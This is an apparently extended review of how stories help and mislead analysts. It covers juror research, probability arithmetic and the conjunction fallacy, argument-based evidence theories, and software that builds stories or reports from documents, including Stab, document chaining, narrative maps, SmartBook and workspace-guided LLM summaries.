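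One case study can show that people reason this way, and how a fragment of a story can reveal a missing step, such as the owner's trip downstairs. The researchers didn't measure accuracy or compare the teams with people who worked without stories, so the study isn't evidence that stories made the teams more accurate. The researchers also had to infer the larger story about each suspect, because neither team wrote one out in full.

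One of the reports shows how a statistic can make a link in a story look firmer than it is. The team cited tests that found secondary transfer in 85% of cases after extended hand-to-hand contact, but the two men had shared a pipe. The 85% figure is also not the probability that the DNA reached the iron through the owner. That probability also depends on whether the owner touched the iron afterwards and how likely it is that the friend touched it himself.

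The researchers also built timelines of each team's work over the two days, marking its key moments. These timelines are the beginnings of a story of the analysis, which is distinct from the story of the events that includes the pipe and the soldering iron.

### When a better story is less probable

Stories can help people think and still mislead them. The main objection to relying on stories has three premises and a conclusion:

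1. People judge a story largely by its coherence, meaning how complete, consistent and plausible it is.
2. A new detail, such as a motive or a missing step, often makes a story more coherent.
3. Unless new evidence comes with it, the detail can't make the story more probable and usually makes it less so, because more things have to be true.
4. People can therefore become more confident in a story as it becomes less probable.

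The juror research supports the premise about coherence. Hastie and Pennington found that consistency and plausibility sway jurors, who give too little weight to the credibility of sources. *Order as a Form of Persuasion* (2022), a Stetson University commentary for trial advocacy teachers, warns that once listeners adopt a story, they reject, minimise or explain away the facts that don't fit. Bex and colleagues, citing earlier work on courtrooms, also warn of "good stories" pushing out "true stories".

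The premise about probability is arithmetic. Suppose the analyst makes these estimates as she adds to her story.

| Claim added to the story | Probability of this claim if the earlier ones are true | Probability of the whole story so far |
|---|---|---|
| The company controls the tanker | 60% | 60% |
| The tanker loaded at the sanctioned terminal | 70% | 42% |
| The company forged the customs papers | 80% | 34% |
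| It did all this because it had lost its usual supplier | 75% | 25% |

Each new claim is more probable than not, and the last supplies the motive that makes the story satisfying. But the chance that the whole story is true has fallen to one in four. Under the US rules for expressing uncertainty, the analyst could call the first claim "likely", but not the story as a whole. People commit what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy when they rate a combination of claims as more probable than one of its parts.

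Detail that comes from new evidence can make a story more probable. Suppose the analyst discovers that the company paid the tanker's crew, and that such a payment is four times as likely if the company controls the tanker as if it doesn't. The odds of control rise from 1.5:1 to 6:1, a probability of about 86%. If her other estimates stay the same, the probability of the four-part story rises from 25% to 36%. So she has no reason to distrust detail in general, but she does need to know whether a particular detail came from a document or from her wish to fill a gap in the story.

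It is less clear how often analysts make this mistake. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter written for intelligence analysts, warns that people often miscalculate the probability of a scenario. Pennington and Hastie showed that presenting the same evidence in a better order can change people's minds, but they did not vary the amount of detail in a story, so it is an inference that an invented motive would also change an analyst's mind.

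### Keeping rival stories side by side

The analyst's 25% also means little until it is compared with the probability of a rival story. In one rival, an unrelated owner used the same registration agent, and the tanker's transmitter broke down. If that story has a probability of 10%, hers is still more likely, though both are probably false. Writing the two side by side makes it harder to mistake the best story so far for the true one.

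At the National Academies workshop, Kerbel favoured competing narratives because he thinks an analyst's job is to tell readers what is possible. But he described two obstacles. Some of his colleagues believe an analyst should predict, and analysts are under pressure to keep their message short and simple.

The juror experiment gives this remedy some support. When both sides were in story order, 59% of students chose "guilty", close to the 63% when both were in witness order. The large swings appeared when only one side was in story order. This suggests that an analyst should develop the rival account as carefully as her favourite, rather than compare a full page with a one-line alternative. But hearing two good stories made the students more confident, so she can't count on a rival story to make her less sure.

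Some analysts already use a method called analysis of competing hypotheses. They make a matrix with a row for each piece of data and a column for each hypothesis, then tally the data consistent with each hypothesis. This makes them consider all the data and all the hypotheses. The National Academies report the objection that the method ignores how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand. For example, the matrix would count the shared address equally for control by the company and control by another firm at that address, even though there are 300 other firms there. The matrix also doesn't show when events happened or what caused them, so the analyst would still need to write out the stories.

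### Tying each link to evidence

Bex and colleagues developed a hybrid theory in which stories explain what happened and arguments support or attack each part of a story. They illustrate it with a simplified Dutch murder case. Nicole Lammers had left Danny Rijkbloem, and she and her parents went to his house to collect her things. A fight broke out, and her father died of a gunshot to the head. The prosecution said Rijkbloem drew a gun and shot him. Rijkbloem said Nicole's mother pulled a gun from her purse, and that it went off by accident when he knocked her hand away.

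Both stories explain the death, so the choice between them depends on the arguments. Nicole's testimony that she saw Rijkbloem shoot her father supports one event in the prosecution's story. Rijkbloem's lawyer can rebut it by using Rijkbloem's own testimony to argue that he didn't fire. The lawyer can also undercut it by arguing that Nicole is lying, which removes a reason to believe that Rijkbloem fired without showing that he didn't. Even if each event in the story has a witness, someone can still attack the links between events, for example by objecting that people don't normally shoot each other over a quarrel.

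Anyone using the theory can then draw up three lists for each story: the evidence that supports it, the evidence that contradicts it, and the events with no evidence either way. To choose between stories, the analyst needs evidence that fits one much better than the other, so counting the entries would be a poor method. The coroner's finding that a bullet killed the father supports both stories equally. The port record confirms that the tanker unloaded, but this would be just as true if a stranger owned the tanker.

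Analysts may find this way of working natural. In *Representing narrative and testimonial knowledge in sense-making software for crime analysis*, van den Braak, van Oostendorp and colleagues observed that Dutch crime analysts tend to build a timeline, add possible causes, and then attach testimony to the events. To test whether others would understand this mixture, the researchers showed diagrams to 27 law students and law-trained doctoral students. Participants could usually interpret a link between two events whether the arrow ran from cause to effect or from effect to cause. Direction mattered more with testimony, where only 15 of the 27 gave the expected interpretation when the arrow ran from an event to the testimony about it.

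The experiment provides evidence about how to draw the diagrams, but it didn't test whether people who use them reach better judgements. *Evidence Assessment in Refugee Law with Stories and Arguments* (Bex and Bex-Reimert, 2016) examined whether the theory could also work for European asylum cases, but it didn't test accuracy either.

The theory also answers only part of the objection. *Taking the dialectical stance in reasoning with evidence and proof* (Bex and Walton, 2019) describes the approach as dialectical rather than probabilistic, meaning that people test a claim through argument and counterargument. An analyst could use it to find that nothing supports her claim about forged papers, but she would still have to multiply her own estimates to find that the whole story has a probability of 25%. The basic formal version also leaves out the strength of arguments, so a far-fetched objection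 can defeat a well-supported claim unless someone adds a way to rank arguments.

### Marking the gaps

Bex and colleagues call an event with no evidence for or against it an "evidential gap". Stories help fill such gaps, since the surrounding events can make a missing one plausible. But the analyst may later forget which events she filled in. If she infers in March that the tanker loaded at the terminal, she may remember in June that she read it somewhere. Pennington and Hastie's memory study suggests that this can happen, because people "recognised" evidence they had never heard when it fitted their story.

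She could prevent this by labelling the event "inferred" when she writes it down, and software could keep the label attached when she copies the event into a draft. The label also helps her see what to check next. For example, satellite images of the terminal from 9 to 12 February might show whether the tanker was ever at the dock. None of these studies tested whether such labels improve judgement, so the case for them rests on the memory results and common sense.

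A story without gaps is not necessarily safer to rely on, particularly when somebody wants to deceive the analyst. A shipowner who can guess which document the analyst is missing may forge it. The analyst would then have evidence for every event in her story, but would still need to ask who had supplied it.

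## How do programs build stories from evidence, and do analysts gain from them?

It takes time to write out two rival stories about the tanker and label every inferred event, so researchers have built programs that propose some or all of a story. It is still unclear whether analysts reach better judgements with these programs. The one controlled comparison described here tested students, and it counted their insights rather than their correct conclusions.

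An early system left the writing to the analyst. Eccles, Kapler and colleagues (2007), in *Stories in GeoTime*, added a text editor to a program that displays events on a map, with time as the vertical axis. While writing, the analyst takes "snapshots" of the display and links to them in the text. A reader who clicks on a link opens the same view, still interactive, and can zoom out to see what the analyst left out. The analyst can also give two competing accounts different colours and hide one at a time.

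GeoTime could automatically find simple patterns, such as possible meetings, unusual speeds and gaps in a track, but Eccles and colleagues had to adjust the settings for almost every dataset. One investigation may count two people as meeting if they were within 50 metres and five minutes of each other, while another may have to count being in the same city on the same day. The team interviewed fourteen analysts before building the prototype, then showed it to analysts over six months. The feedback was enthusiastic, but the researchers loaded the data and presented the examples themselves, so the feedback mostly shows that analysts liked the idea.

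### Matching events to a script

Stab, a program from the Georgia Institute of Technology, itself proposes the story. Its name is short for "story abduction", where abduction means inferring the best explanation for a set of data. In *Interactive Story Authoring for Knowledge-Based Support for Investigative Analysis*, Goel, Sinharoy and colleagues (2010) wanted to counter three common errors: analysts lose track of some of their hypotheses, settle on one too early, and then look mainly for evidence that supports it.

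Stab has a library of scripts, each describing a type of crime as a goal and the steps towards it. In "Rob a Store", someone without money wants some, so he goes to the store, breaks in and takes the money. Breaking in is a smaller goal that he can achieve through the window or the door. In a longer script, a politician gets rid of an election opponent by exposing a scandal or having him killed.

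Stab takes as input a list of events, each paired with the state it brings about. For example, the event of someone stealing $40 from a tyre shop is paired with the state of someone having the money. Stab matches the events to steps in its scripts and turns the matching scripts into rival stories. Each story comes with a goal for the people in it, a summary of the evidence, and a confidence value that depends on how many of the script's steps the events matched.

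People did much of the work before Stab ran. Goel's team started with over a thousand fictional news stories, kept about a hundred that suggested something illegal or unethical, and extracted the events by hand because they could find no program that did it accurately. A current language model could probably do much of the extraction. The researchers also wrote the scripts, seven for the crimes in one fictional dataset and four more for those in another. They wrote them after seeing the cases, so nobody knows how well the scripts would cover a new one.

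Stab draws each story as a diagram and lets the analyst select the evidence for part of it, so she can see quite well what the program has linked. In the first version, she had to read program code to inspect the scripts. Stab2, the 2010 version, had an editor in which she could draw a new script, switch off a step, and run the program again to see what changed. It still could not explain its reasoning or justify its conclusions.

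A wrong match can be harmful because it also attributes a motive. Suppose the analyst writes a script for evading sanctions with four steps: set up a firm, give it a tanker, load in secret, and sell the oil. A new firm's registration matches the first step, but so would the registration of any of the 300 other companies at its address. If Stab accepts a match to an innocent firm, it represents that firm as trying to hide a ship. A confidence value that counts matched steps offers little protection, because registering a firm would count as much as loading in secret.

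Stab's library also contained only crimes. With scripts for both, the program could compare sanctions evasion with smuggling, but it could never generate the explanation that the tanker's transmitter broke down. An analyst using Stab2 would have to draw that script herself and make sure the input included innocent events. *Playing Detective* (2009), an earlier report on Stab, says only that such programs "may support" analysts. The 2010 report illustrates Stab2 with examples rather than a study of people using it.

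### Finding the middle of a story

Sometimes an analyst needs to find out whether two people are connected, such as a revolutionary in South America and a farmer in the Pacific Northwest who share a surname. Hossain, Andrews and colleagues (2011), in *Helping Intelligence Analysts Make Connections*, built a program that looks for a chain of documents linking one to the other, in which each document is similar enough to the next. They call this chain a story, though it doesn't represent goals or causes.

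The project began with five government analysts, who told the researchers that they used software mainly to search at the start of their work and to write up at the end. In between, they printed documents, marked them and laid them out on a table. The researchers then gave them a fictional case of about 240 documents, of which only about ten mattered, and a wall of eight screens with basic search tools. Most of the analysts identified the main themes but did not connect them into the plot. The chaining program did not exist yet, so this study shows why analysts might need such a program but not whether it helps them.

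The program first drops very common words and reduces each document to a list of weighted words. A word gets more weight if it is frequent in that document and rare in the others. The analyst then chooses the first and last documents and the greatest distance she will accept between neighbours. The program searches outwards from the first document, favouring routes with a short total distance so far and a short remaining distance to the last one. For two documents, it adds up the differences between their word weights and divides by the sum of the larger weights:

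distance = Σ |weight in document 1 − weight in document 2| ÷ Σ (the larger of the two weights)

The distance is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no words in common. If every word has a weight of 1, the distance is the share of the words that appear in only one of the two documents.

Suppose the analyst wants a chain from the company's registration to a port record that gives the ship's number but not its name, *Marlin*. Her archive contains four short documents.

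| Document | Words left after dropping the common ones |
|---|---|
| A. Company's registration | company, director, street, agent |
| B. New firm's registration | firm, street, agent, *Marlin* |
| C. Position report | *Marlin*, ship's number, terminal, February |
| D. Port record | ship's number, oil, port, February |

A and D have no words in common, so the program can't link them directly. A and B contain six different words between them and share two. Each of the other four appears in only one document, so the distance is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. B and C contain seven different words and share only *Marlin*, so the distance is 6 ÷ 7, or 0.86. The last column of the next table shows the distances if the ship's name and number each have a weight of 5 because they are rare.

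| Neighbours | Words in common | Distance if all words weigh 1 | Distance if name and number weigh 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | street, agent | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| B and C | *Marlin* | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| C and D | ship's number, February | 0.67 | 0.57 |

If the analyst accepts distances up to 0.9, the program finds the chain A–B–C–D with either set of weights. If she lowers the limit to 0.75, the chain breaks, and there is no other route because every other pair is at distance 1. With equal weights, the program rejects the link between B and C, which is good evidence because the name identifies a particular ship, and keeps the link based on an address that 300 other companies use. When rare words weigh more, it rejects the address link instead. The real program weights words in roughly this second way, but also adjusts for the length of each list.

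A broken chain is therefore poor evidence that two things are unconnected, because the documents may describe the same ship in different words.

### Strict settings and weak links

Real documents share a much smaller part of their vocabulary, so Hossain and colleagues used limits close to 1. In one fictional case, they asked for a chain from a Russian bioweapons scientist to a money launderer. With a limit of 0.99, the program joined them through a single document, but the second link rested on the words "request", "live", "name" and "september". With a stricter limit of 0.96, it found a longer chain that went through an intercepted phone call, but one link rested on "central", "havana", "cuba", "middle" and "east", and the researchers called that link vague.

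Showing the shared words is still one of the method's main advantages, because an analyst can dismiss a link based on the word "september" in seconds without knowing how the search works.

She can also require every pair of neighbours to belong to a clique, which is a group of documents (three or four, for example) that are all close to each other. The researchers use cliques to collect evidence around a link. When they required groups of four in the bioweapons case, the program added phone calls about gem sales and documents on the launderer's ties to militants. But in the shipping example, any other firm registered through the same agent would have a document close to both A and B. If the analyst asked for more evidence that the two firms are connected, she could receive many registrations that have no bearing on who owns the tanker.

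The researchers tested the chains by comparing them with eight fragments that an analyst had pieced together. The program found six directly. The other two were among the surrounding documents or could be assembled from several chains. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many other chains looked just as good but were no use, which an analyst with limited time needs to know.

The researchers also gave each chain a p-value by multiplying the p-values of its groups. This is a bad way to judge a long chain, because a chain can look significant merely by being long. Ten links that each had an even chance of arising at random would get a combined value of about 0.001.

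*Storytelling in Entity Networks to Support Intelligence Analysts* (Hossain, Butler and colleagues, 2012) describes a program that builds chains of people, organisations and places. It treats them as close if they tend to appear in the same documents. In the paper's fictional case, a misleading chain links Osama bin Laden to a Russian named Igor Kolokov through Cairo. Both men may have visited the city, but this hardly matters if their visits were years apart. The analyst can tell the program to link only through people and organisations, and to keep places and dates as context. The program then links the two men through Saeed Hasham, whom bin Laden recruited and who recruited Kolokov.

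That filter would not help the shipping analyst much, because the agent who registered both firms is also a person or an organisation. If even one link in a chain is wrong, the chain is not evidence that its two ends are connected.

The choice of starting document matters too. For a fictional case with 4,447 documents, Hossain and colleagues used a topic classifier to pick 122 possible starting points, all of which it had labelled "law and crime" or failed to classify. The search could still use the whole collection, but if the first sign of a plot had been in a business story, the analyst would not have thought to start there.

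### Maps of events

Unlike a chain, which has only one path, a narrative map has a main story with side stories branching off. Each news article is one event, and the arrows between events always point forward in time. *Semantic Interaction for Narrative Map Sensemaking* (Keith-Norambuena, German and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version. The program turns each article into a list of numbers, so that articles with similar meanings get similar lists, and groups the articles by topic. It then selects the events and arrows that give the map the greatest "coherence" while meeting a requirement for "coverage".

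Coherence here combines how similar the content of two articles is with how closely their topic groups are related. Coverage requires the map to include diverse topics. Without this requirement, a map of a protest movement could consist entirely of very similar articles about one march.

This idea of coherence is much narrower than the one in research on jurors, because it involves no motives or causes. Two articles can be alike without one event having led to the other. But an arrow from "fuel runs short" to "crowds gather" looks like a causal claim, and an analyst who reads it that way may report a cause that nobody has established. She can open both articles and judge for herself, though the program's reason for the arrow is harder to inspect than in the chain method, since lists of numbers don't show which words or ideas two articles share.

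The user can set the length of the main story, the amount of coverage, and how strongly the program should prefer events close together in time. In the interactive version, she can also edit the map by adding or deleting an arrow, pinning an article so that it stays, removing one, or grouping articles into a topic of her own. The program takes these changes into account when it builds the next map.

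### Thirty-three students and the Cuban protests

Keith-Norambuena and colleagues tested whether such maps help. They recruited 36 students, mostly in computer science, and kept 33 after removing dropouts and people who failed attention checks. Ten students got a searchable timeline, thirteen a basic map, and ten the interactive map. After 15 minutes of training on other data, the students had an hour to explore 160 news articles about the 2021 protests in Cuba. Their task was to find as many insights as possible into the protests' causes and effects while thinking aloud, and to write a report.

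| | Timeline | Basic map | Interactive map |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level insights, average | 13.5 | 16.9 | 19.7 |
| Detailed insights, average | 40.5 | 51.6 | 63.6 |
| Usefulness, out of 5 | 4.10 | 4.31 | 4.80 |
| Ease of use, out of 5 | 4.50 | 4.00 | 3.60 |

The interactive map significantly outperformed the timeline on both high-level insights (p = 0.00078) and detailed ones (p = 0.0018). The basic map did not significantly outperform the timeline on either high-level insights (p = 0.055) or detailed ones (p = 0.143), though the first result was close. The two maps did not differ significantly on either measure. The paper concludes that maps in general outperform timelines, but the basic map's results do not fully support that claim.

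It also argues that the gap between the two maps is large and that about 20 people per group would be enough to confirm it. That estimate assumes the real difference is as big as the one in this sample, but with groups of ten and thirteen, part of that difference could easily be luck.

The researchers' way of counting insights could have favoured the interactive map, because they included insights inferred from people's actions, such as removing an article from a biased source, and the interactive map allowed more kinds of action. When they left out the inferred insights, the interactive map still beat the timeline (p = 0.028 for high-level insights and 0.022 for detailed ones). The first author counted the insights and other members of the team reviewed the counts, but nobody measured how closely two people counting independently would agree.

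The timeline's search order may also have put it at a disadvantage. It listed recent events first, and people tended to look only at the first few pages of results, so they read more about the later stages of the protests. People with maps read evenly across the whole period. Some of the maps' advantage could therefore be due to showing people a better selection of articles, and sorting the timeline's results differently might have reduced it.

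An insight also may not be true or important. Listing twenty causes of a protest doesn't show that a student could pick out the main one, as an analyst usually has to. The three groups of students rated their tools about equally on how well the tools represented the story.

The ten people with the interactive map rated the usefulness of its editing features 4.2 out of 5 on average, and their trust in the model 3.8. With so few people, that gap could easily be chance (p = 0.168). The researchers suggest that trust may have been lower because an edit can mean several things. Someone who deletes an arrow may mean that the two events are unrelated, that one source is unreliable, or that the link is true but uninteresting. If the program picks the wrong interpretation, the next map may surprise her. The researchers recommend showing users how the program interpreted each edit.

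Some students used the editing tools to remove sources they thought sensational or unreliable. Others set up their own topics before exploring and said this helped them organise their thinking. Both uses are sensible, but an analyst could use the same tools to make the map fit a story she already favours. A list of what she had removed would help a colleague check for this.

### Drafting the whole report

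SmartBook starts with news articles and produces a situation report, a document that tells decision-makers how an event is developing. Reddy, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *SMARTBOOK*, tested it mainly on news about the war in Ukraine. It works in five steps:

1. It divides the period into spans of two weeks and sorts short news summaries into groups by the words they use. Each group is a major event and becomes a chapter.
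2. A small language model writes a headline for the chapter, and the program searches Google News for more articles with it.
3. GPT-4 reads the articles and writes strategic questions, for example about the motives behind an attack. Another model removes duplicates.
4. For each question, one model picks out sentences that seem to answer it. Another scores them, and the program keeps the best five passages.
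5. GPT-4 summarises those passages as an answer to the question, with citations.

In SmartBook, an analyst can click from a summary to the claims behind it, then to the passage and the news source, which is rated for political bias. She can choose a short, standard or long summary but can change little else, and two of the analysts who tried it called it "one size fits all".

The researchers had interviewed the same ten analysts, recruited through their own networks, while designing it. All had military backgrounds and one to ten years' experience writing intelligence reports. Eight judged an AI tool by much the same standards as a colleague: dependable information, clear reasoning and verifiable facts. Four of the ten wanted a say in everything from the choice of sources to the shape of the narrative, while the other six were content to review the output as they would a junior colleague's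 work.

When the analysts tried SmartBook, they checked its sources closely at first and less often as they got used to it. Eight of the ten agreed that its information was accurate and reliable. Three felt they needed to do further research before trusting it, while three felt no such need. Two said their trust would depend on how much harm a mistake could do.

They may have relaxed too soon. Reddy and colleagues used a separate model to check the citations and found that 97% of sentences had one, but only 69.2% were fully supported by the passages they cited. The checking model makes mistakes, and a sentence without full support may still be true. But for an analyst who must be able to trace her claims back to their sources, a citation that doesn't support its sentence is arguably worse than none, because it makes her less likely to check.

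Two people who had served on Canadian government boards also tried the system as readers of finished reports. They mostly used the summaries and cared less about sources than about getting information quickly in the right format. If an analyst misses a false statement, readers like these will probably miss it too.

### How good were the drafts?

Raters judged that at least 82% of SmartBook's questions had some strategic value, and that about 93% led to summaries with useful tactical information. In a comparison of 50 summaries, students with experience in language processing gave SmartBook 4.17 out of 5 for usefulness. A language model with web search got 3.83, and a version of SmartBook that summarised whole articles without first picking out claims got 3.77. All three used GPT-3.5 for this test, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models an analyst could use today.

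In the most informative test, one analyst with ten years' experience edited 94 SmartBook summaries until they met professional standards. The analyst left 15% unchanged. Across the set, insertions came to 49.6% and deletions to only 2.3%, which the researchers took as a sign that SmartBook provides a good first draft. Among the summaries with faults, over half were incomplete, 18.6% contained inaccurate information and 14.6% irrelevant material.

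The low figure for deletions doesn't rule out serious mistakes, because these can be very short. One of the paper's sample summaries says that a missile attack on Dnipro killed nine people, "including a 15-year old girl, Kyrylo Tymoshenko". Kyrylo is a man's name, and Tymoshenko was then a senior official in the Ukrainian president's office, who had probably announced the girl's death. Deleting the two-word name fixes the sentence, but an analyst who didn't recognize it would have no reason to delete it, because nothing in the sentence shows that the program has merged two people.

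The main difference from the older methods is that errors in a SmartBook summary can be harder to spot. An analyst can tell that a link in a document chain is weak when she sees that it depends on the word "september". A wrong link in a SmartBook summary can read just like a correct one, so she has to open the source to find it. The editing study didn't compare correcting a draft with writing one from scratch, so it can't show whether SmartBook saves time once she has checked everything.

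Newer systems differ in how much of the structure they leave to the analyst. In *VisPile*, the analyst sorts documents into piles, then asks a language model to summarise a pile or map the relationships in it. The program also has functions for checking the evidence that the model and a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts) produce. Six professional intelligence analysts tried it on a set of documents. Their feedback can help the designers but doesn't show whether the analysts' conclusions improved. The CIA has gone further in practice with its AI-generated report, but the report's quality is unknown.

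## How can a record of past work give analyst and tool a shared understanding?

A finished report contains an analyst's conclusions but little about how she reached them. The shipping analyst may write that the company probably controls the tanker, without mentioning the subsidiaries she ruled out or the address she spent a morning investigating without result. Researchers call the record of how someone did an analysis its analytic provenance. It includes searches, documents read, notes and discarded hypotheses.

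Analytic provenance seems well suited to supplying the "public events so far" in the common ground between analyst and tool, but this is an inference. Block, Esmaeili and colleagues (2022) write in *The Influence of Visual Provenance Representations on Strategies in a Collaborative Hand-off* that records of past work can help human collaborators establish common ground. North, Harden and colleagues propose common ground between an analyst and an AI in *Space to Think as a Common Ground for Human-AI Sensemaking*, in the form of a workspace that both can read and change. Neither paper refers to "public events so far".

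An event is public when each party knows that the other knows about it, and a log alone doesn't make an analyst's past work public in this sense. The program may have a list of every document she opened, but she can't tell which ones affect its recommendations, and the list leaves out work she did elsewhere, such as a phone call to a port. She needs a summary of the record that is short enough to read, and a way to correct it.

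### Turning a log into a readable account

Block, Honeycutt and colleagues (2024), in *From Data Dump to Digestible Chunks*, describe a program that turns the log of a session into a page of short summaries, which they call cards. It works in four steps:

1. **Capture.** The analyst's software logs each search, highlight, note and opened document in order.
2. **Convert.** The program replaces each document in the log with a list of weighted words, much as Hossain's document-chaining program does. It treats searches, highlights and notes as short documents.
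3. **Split.** It cuts the session at the point where the words before and after differ most, then does the same to the pieces. The researchers settled on ten cuts, which produce 11 segments.
4. **Summarise.** For each segment, it picks out the words with the most weight, as a guide to what interested the analyst, along with the people and places that came up most. It then puts these into ready-made sentences.

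Real word lists are long, but the splitting step is easy to follow if each document is reduced to a single number. Suppose the shipping analyst opens six documents, and the only thing that matters is how much of each document's weight falls on words about ownership.

| Document, in the order she opened it | Weight on ownership words |
|---|---|
| Company's registration | 0.9 |
| New firm's registration | 0.8 |
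| Registration agent's client list | 0.8 |
| Port record | 0.1 |
| Position report | 0.2 |
| Customs paper | 0.1 |

A cut after the third document separates averages of 0.83 and 0.13, a difference of 0.70. A cut after the second would separate 0.85 and 0.30, a difference of 0.55, and the remaining positions give no larger difference. The program therefore cuts after the third document, the client list. The first card might list "agent" and "address", and the second "tanker" and "terminal".

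The cut marks a change in what she was reading, but not necessarily in what she was thinking. She might read the registrations once to show that the company controls the tanker, and again to test whether someone else does. The words would be the same both times, so the program would probably put two opposite lines of reasoning on one card.

The researchers tried the method on five sets of logs, including 24 sessions in which students investigated fictional mysteries. They then showed cards to five people with experience as US Defense Department analysts. Each participant looked at cards for four sessions and judged whether the person in each session had explored broadly or pursued a target, kept track of findings in the tool or in their head, and searched systematically or by trial and error. Their judgements matched the answer key 76.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

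They did best on how people kept track of findings (90%), as expected, since the cards list notes and highlights. They got 80% on breadth but only 60% on search style, or 12 right answers out of 20. Someone flipping a coin would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. One of the researchers also wrote the answer key, so a low score could partly reflect disagreement over what counts as systematic.

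Block and colleagues say they wanted to learn which features matter to analysts rather than to confirm that the method works. The experts found search terms and notes especially informative, while two of them had no interest in how many documents someone had opened or for how long. They wanted to know why the person had moved from one topic to the next and why the program had split the session where it did. A designer can add the program's reasons fairly easily, but a log doesn't contain the person's reasons unless the person writes them down.

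A collaborator also ran the method on 24 hours of searches from a real intelligence office. The log didn't include the documents people had found, so the program divided the day using only details of the searches. Staff who saw the result in informal meetings were enthusiastic about reviewing work this way, though few had opinions about particular features.

### Handing an investigation to someone else

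The 2022 study tested whether seeing a predecessor's work changes what the next analyst does. Block and colleagues gave 36 students, most of them studying computing, 30 minutes to work out whether arms dealers had spread a mysterious disease. The students had 103 fictional documents, of which only 16 were relevant. Every student also received a note with tentative, partly correct findings from "Analyst A". A researcher had acted out Analyst A's investigation.

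Twelve students had only the note. Another twelve had the note and a coverage view, which listed countries and showed how much Analyst A had read of the material on each. The remaining twelve had the note and a history view, which divided A's work into 11 segments and listed the searches and highlights in each.

Neither view had a statistically significant effect on which strategy students used. The researchers identified four strategies: following keywords, moving around without a clear plan, retracing A's steps, and starting over. Students with the history view seemed more likely to retrace A's steps, and students with the coverage view seemed more likely to follow keywords, but with twelve people per group this could be chance. The researchers found no meaningful differences in the students' written conclusions either.

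The history view did change some narrower behaviour. Students who had it did most of their searching and filtering in the first half of the session, significantly earlier than both other groups. Documents that A had not read also made up a smaller share of those they opened than of those opened by the group with only the note (p < 0.05).

The history group's lower share of new documents may reflect the smaller number of documents they opened rather than a loss of independence. They opened a median of 28.5 documents, compared with 41.5 for the group with only the note, and the groups did not differ significantly in how many of A's documents they reopened. For example, if two students each reopen nine of the 15 documents that A read, 70% of the documents are new for a student who opens 30 in total and 80% for one who opens 45.

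The students with the history view probably had less time for new material because they had to make sense of A's work as well as the case. Many felt overwhelmed by the extra information, and most were hesitant about their conclusions. But these students were inexperienced and had only half an hour. A professional who takes over a case for several months could find her predecessor's history worth a morning of study.

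Four students ignored A's work for at least the first 15 minutes because they worried about bias or wanted to compare their own view with A's later. An agency that wants a second opinion could therefore withhold the record until the second analyst has reached a conclusion. An analyst continuing the work, however, needs the record from the start.

### Inferring what the analyst is trying to do

A program can also use the record to choose recommendations. *Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics Using Task-Driven Recommendations* (Cook, Cramer and colleagues, 2015) presents the Active Data Environment, a prototype workspace in which the analyst lays out her material. The program infers her task from what she does there, then uses a model of analytic tasks to suggest data and relationships. She doesn't have to learn how to adjust the underlying models. The paper's use case shows how such help might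 work, but not whether analysts would benefit from it.

The inference can easily be wrong. Suppose the shipping analyst opens the registrations of five firms at the agent's address. The program infers that she is looking for other firms the company controls, and recommends more registrations from that address. But she opened them to find out whether the agent also works for unrelated firms, which would make the shared address weak evidence. After five registrations, she has concluded that it is weak. The next ten recommendations are all registrations, when she now needs evidence that doesn't depend on the address, such as payments to the tanker's crew.

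More clicks of the same kind would not correct the mistake. Suppose the program starts with an 80% probability that an analyst at this stage is looking for controlled firms and a 20% probability that she is testing the address. She would open registrations for either purpose, and if she is equally likely to do so in both cases, five clicks won't change the probabilities. If she then opens a recommended registration out of curiosity, a program that treats clicks as approval will wrongly become more confident that she is looking for controlled firms.

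If the program guesses the analyst's purpose wrongly, it can distort her judgement as well as waste her time. After seeing fifteen firms at one address, she may start to suspect that the company runs a hidden fleet, even though the program selected those firms based on that guess.

One remedy is for the tool to display its guess about what the analyst meant. *Semantic Prompting* (Tang, Tahmid and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called S-PRISM that revises a report when its user rearranges her documents. The user puts documents into frames, highlights text and attaches notes. When she presses a button, the program infers what she meant by these actions, displays that inference, and marks the sentences it has changed.

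Fourteen people recruited through university mailing lists tried S-PRISM. Some highlighted keywords inside a frame and expected the words to appear in the matching paragraph, but the program treated highlights as emphasis for the whole report. Three people's reports were less complete as a result. Six others got around the problem by writing notes to tell the program where the words belonged. One wrote that a keyword "is missing in the generated paragraph".

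All fourteen participants considered seeing the program's reasoning essential. But nobody used a version without that display, so the study can't show how much it helped. The display also didn't prevent every failure. In a separate test on 35 prepared cases, S-PRISM's revisions reflected only about 68% of the user's actions, and the researchers acknowledge that users can't always tell why an action had no effect.

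If the shipping analyst had seen the line "Looking for other firms this company controls", she could have corrected it in a few words. She and the program would then both have had access to the purpose of her five clicks, which is much closer to a public event than the clicks are.

### Giving a language model the analyst's workspace

Analysts often spread documents out, group them and write notes on them to keep track of their thinking. Researchers at Virginia Tech call this arrangement a "Space to Think". It records the analysis, but mainly preserves the latest state of the analyst's thinking rather than the steps that led there. North and colleagues had a language model summarise a set of documents with and without the contents of a workspace a person had made.

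| | Documents alone | With the workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, out of 30 | 11.0 | 19.5 |
| Quality, out of 60 | 34.2 | 49.0 |
| Total, out of 90 | 45.2 | 68.5 |

The improvement is large, but the short paper doesn't name the dataset or model version, or give the number of workspaces or runs. These averages don't show whether the result would hold for another analyst or case.

*Steering LLM Summarization with Visual Workspaces for Sensemaking* (Tang, Krokos and colleagues, 2024), a longer paper from an overlapping team, describes a similar experiment in more detail. It may not be the same experiment, because the scoring scale is different. The team used a fictional terrorist plot with 40 documents, 23 of them relevant, and ran each version of the prompt ten times with GPT-4o.

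| What GPT-4o received | Average correctness |
|---|---|
| All the documents | 34.4% |
| Only the relevant documents | 45.5% |
| Relevant documents in groups | 65.2% |
| The same groups with labels | 75.9% |
| Labelled groups, highlights and notes | 84.2% |

The researchers, rather than an analyst, built this workspace from the answer key. They sorted the documents into the correct groups and added a note identifying the plot's main coordinator, so some of the improvement came from giving the model parts of the answer. GPT-4o also graded the reports, using a fixed list of criteria.

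The experiment suggests that a model can make good use of an excellent workspace, but it didn't test a flawed one. If the shipping analyst put an innocent firm's tanker in a group labelled "company's ships", the model could well write a fluent report that repeated her mistake. She might even take the report as confirmation, although it was based on her own grouping.
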